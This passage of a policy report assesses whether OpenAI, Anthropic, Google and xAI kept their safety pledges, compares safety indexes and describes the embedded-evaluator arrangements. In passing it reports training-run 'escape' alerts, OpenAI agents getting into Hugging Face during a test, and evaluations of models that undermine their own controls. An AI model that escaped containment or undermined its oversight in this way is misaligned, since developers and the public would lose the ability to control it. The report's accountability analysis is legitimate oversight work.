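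| Escape during training | OpenAI: gather more evidence of safety | Restarting its largest RL run | Restarted after ten days, did not publish the evidence | *Cannot be checked* |
| Escape during training | OpenAI: clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes or pause | Continuing the activity | Let a run continue for about two and a half hours | *Broken*, apparently |
| Unauthorized actions | OpenAI: hold models to an "extremely high bar" | Release | Canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, released GPT-6.2 Astra, published no bar | *Cannot be checked* |
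| AI that speeds up AI research | Anthropic: wait 14 days | Using a new model for capabilities research | Published no usage records | *Cannot be checked* |
| Dangers that outgrow safeguards | Anthropic: define ASL-4 | Reaching ASL-3 | Dropped the promise seven months earlier | *Changed before it fell due* |
| Dangers that outgrow safeguards | Anthropic: have safeguards ready for higher thresholds | Training or release | Replaced the pledge in February 2026 | *Changed before it fell due* |
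| Dangers that stay hidden | OpenAI: publish a system card for deep research | Wider access | Published it the same day | *Kept* |
| Dangers that stay hidden | Google: report on significant new models | Release | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card after 22 days | *Disputed* |
| Dangers that stay hidden | xAI: finish its safety framework | A three-month deadline | Finished about three months late | *Broken* |
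| Dangers that stay hidden | Six companies: accept outside audits | None named | Need not publish the results | *Cannot be checked* |

### What the kept pledges have in common

Precise wording does not explain why developers kept some pledges. Of the five kept pledges, only two were precise, the one to keep Mythos Preview from the public and the one to publish a card for deep research. The other three rest on loose terms such as "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI apparently broke a pledge that set a limit in minutes, and xAI missed a deadline it had set in months. Precise wording makes a breach easier to establish, but it doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check. For example, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company observes its 14-day wait.

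Pledges were more often found to have been kept when they fell due at an event the public could see. Nine of the twenty pledges fell due at a release or a widening of access, and developers kept five of these and clearly broke none. The other eleven concerned training, internal use, calendar dates or the company's own rules, and none of them has a finding of *kept*. A company chooses when to release a model, so it can finish the safeguards first. An event that the company itself defines is much less binding. Anthropic tied its ASL-4 promise to reaching ASL-3, then withdrew the promise before reaching that level.

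Whether a pledge gets a clear finding depends mostly on whether there is evidence from outside the company. Anyone could see that Mythos Preview was not on general sale and compare the dates of xAI's two frameworks. All six pledges that cannot be checked lack this kind of evidence. Companies' better record on release pledges may partly reflect this difference, because they may also keep internal pledges that outsiders can't confirm. The public knows about the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September only because OpenAI reported it.

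How hard a pledge is to keep may matter as much as its wording. Publishing a card takes little effort, and Anthropic had planned Opus 4's protections months ahead. Stopping all development of a flagship model is expensive. The main exception to the pattern of developers keeping easier pledges is Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview from the public, since the company gave up sales to do it. Twenty hand-picked pledges are too few to separate these explanations, especially since the pledges that were easiest to see were often also the easiest to keep.

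### The check, step by step

Anyone can do most of this work with public documents. Each step can fail in its own way.

1. Save a dated copy of the pledge that was in force. This is harder if a company has two texts on one subject, like OpenAI's two frameworks with their very different definitions of serious harm.
2. Find the trigger. Some triggers have no clear boundary, such as the "new kind of attack" in OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking.
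3. Find out who decides whether the trigger has fired, and on what evidence. The evidence may be thin: METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4.6's research ability mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff.
4. List the safeguards that the developer owes. The list may be empty, as it was for Astra, because OpenAI had published no Critical standard.
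5. Date the conduct, using one time zone. Outsiders often cannot date internal steps, such as the start of large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex.
6. Look for evidence from victims, government testers, courts and parliaments. Some of it may be one side's allegation, like the 80 incidents that California's attorney general cites in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which ITPro reported.
7. Read the change log for edits made shortly before the pledge fell due. The log may leave something out, as Anthropic's main version history did with the ASL-4 promise.

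The last step can change the finding to *changed before it fell due*. Without the saved copy from the first step, a reader might not know the duty had existed.

OpenAI's duty to guard GPT-5.3-Codex against misalignment shows how the steps fit together. The April 2025 framework was in force, OpenAI was treating the model as High, and the framework listed the safeguard, though OpenAI denied that it applied. The fifth step cannot be completed because nobody outside the company has the evidence to date the internal deployment. The change log shows no amendment that would make the finding *changed before it fell due*, so the finding remains *disputed*.

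### What share of the pledges did developers keep?

The table has five pledges that developers kept, three that they broke, two that they changed before they fell due, four that are disputed and six that cannot be checked. Leaving out those six gives

5 / (20 − 6) = 5 / 14, or about 36%.

Counting them as failures gives

5 / 20 = 25%.

The two results differ only because they rest on different assumptions about the six uncheckable pledges. If we leave them out, we assume that developers keep such pledges about as often as the rest. That may be too generous, because a company that has met its standard usually has a reason to publish the proof. But companies also have good reasons to keep their security controls secret, so counting all six as failures may be too harsh. If developers did keep all six, the share kept would be 11 of 20, or 55%.

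The disputed pledges affect the first result even more. Both calculations count them as not kept. If all four disputes were resolved in the developers' favor, the shares would rise to 64% and 45%. Someone who wanted to make the industry look better could also count only the pledges found *kept* or *broken*, and report that developers kept five out of eight.

The shares also depend on which pledges are included. Most of the smaller ones in the eight cases cannot be checked, so adding them would lower the second share much more than the first. Every pledge also has the same weight, although publishing a card on time matters far less than halting work on a dangerous model. The shares are therefore a poor measure of how trustworthy developers are. They are more useful as a warning that anyone else's single figure can change greatly depending on how missing evidence is treated.

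### Scores for what companies did

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments those companies had made to the White House by July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

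The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question if they found no public evidence that it had done what it promised. This counts uncheckable pledges as failures, so the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, but they think it is fair to judge companies this way because the promises themselves were so public.

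The effect is strongest for the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the individual results. Three companies earned two of the three available points, and the remaining two can only have earned one each, which makes 8 points out of 48, or about 17%.

Other choices raised scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-made images and audio, many of them because they made no models of that kind. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if something else they did worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

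The two scorers gave the same first answer 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. That is only moderate agreement, since two people choosing yes or no by flipping coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfillment, and that companies report afterward on what they did.

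The scores also stop at the end of 2024, before the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's first place fairly reflects its published practices at that time, but it is little evidence of how the company acted after it had a Critical model.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, checks only that company, comparing its conduct with 20 concessions it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the campaign's view, the most important concession requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when making safety and security decisions. An outsider would need records of the directors' discussions to confirm that they considered nothing else. But OpenAI can't simply revise these concessions as it can its own framework, because it made them to public officials.

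### Scores that mix documents and conduct

The best-known ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), assesses both what nine companies write and what they do. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the six categories as risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Reviewers use public data as well as information from the companies.

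Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

The institute, for example, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the index on July 7, four days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during a test. The ranking may have been a reasonable judgment of OpenAI's methods compared with those of other companies, but it did not show whether the company's test environment would contain its agents.

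Cooperating with the institute may also affect a company's grade, because survey answers give reviewers more to credit and criticize. Five of the eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is the most useful result for checking pledges, but a letter grade doesn't show it. Anthropic still ranked first. A company's overall grade can rise because it publishes more research or better reports, even while it withdraws the promise that would have burdened it most.

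### Scores for what frameworks say

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in four areas of risk management. On each criterion, 0% means no evidence and 100% means the highest possible standard. The scores are evidence only about the texts, so a company that ignored its own rules could still do well.

Total scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest in two of the four areas, governance (49%) and the treatment of risks (41%). Low scores depend heavily on how demanding the top of the scale is, so they are more useful for finding gaps than for deciding whether a framework is good enough.

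The rankings also depend on what the graders include. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but the blog AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Other indexes also grade safety research and model cards, which probably explains some of the difference. The study also assumes that a better framework means less risk. The Astra case is a reason to doubt this, because OpenAI's halt clause is among the strictest sentences in any framework, and the dispute is about whether the company followed it.

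### Who the embedded evaluators are

Most of the pledges that can't be checked from outside concern work inside a company, so checking them requires inside access. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are meant to do this checking. They are independent researchers with access similar to an employee's.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and added METR on October 15. It also named SecureBio and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others.

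Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, describes three tiers of access, with METR the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

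OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Assignment | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
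| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety cases |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI has not spelled out |

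Goodfire's case is unusual because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

### What they may publish, and who pays

The companies and the evaluators argued over publication for weeks. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI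 said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

METR got the best terms. It can publish its assessments of Anthropic without approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Redactions can still matter a great deal, as they did in METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research, a study METR began before Anthropic announced these terms.

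At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved, Boise State Public Radio reported.

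Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. If it studied GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the public would not learn what it found. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

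Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had warned against this kind of tie in an open letter. Anthropic was discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

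Self-funding protects a small nonprofit's independence but limits how much work it can take on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". A fund financed by an industry-wide fee and distributed by a public body would support more work without compromising independence, but no such fund exists.

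### Can evaluators be independent of the company they examine?

Critics object that the developer decides almost everything. OpenAI chooses the assessors, approves their individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI. An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, even without being asked.

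Evaluators also need employees to speak candidly. In October, OpenAI fired three staff members for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Still, Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to point evaluators to a problem.

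Developers reply that they have real secrets to protect and that evaluators can leak them, which is a fair concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key was only for public models. The better reply is that invited evaluators can evidently publish unwelcome findings, since METR depended on Anthropic's invitation for both of the reviews in which it criticized the company's risk reports. The right to report a refusal also helps, because a company that blocks access will have to explain why.

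Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. But a bank cannot pick its inspectors or end their stay, and the inspectors have legal powers to demand records. The arrangement lacks these safeguards, though some of the coming audit laws may supply part of them. For now, either developer could let an arrangement lapse.

Outside researchers can be given access and still be unable to investigate thoroughly. Those who examined the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than a human researcher's. The underlying tests are also weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings tested.

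Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Because Altman set no date, OpenAI could still keep the pledge by widening access later. thezvi welcomes the pilots but suspects OpenAI is retreating from the pledge.

He also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Assessors may still settle some questions indirectly. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect release decisions in a second assessment planned for early 2027, which could reveal what its "extremely high bar" requires. At Anthropic, METR's access might let it inspect the records needed to confirm the 14-day wait. None of the four assignments at OpenAI covers protection against theft, or whether the company had a Critical standard before it continued developing Astra.
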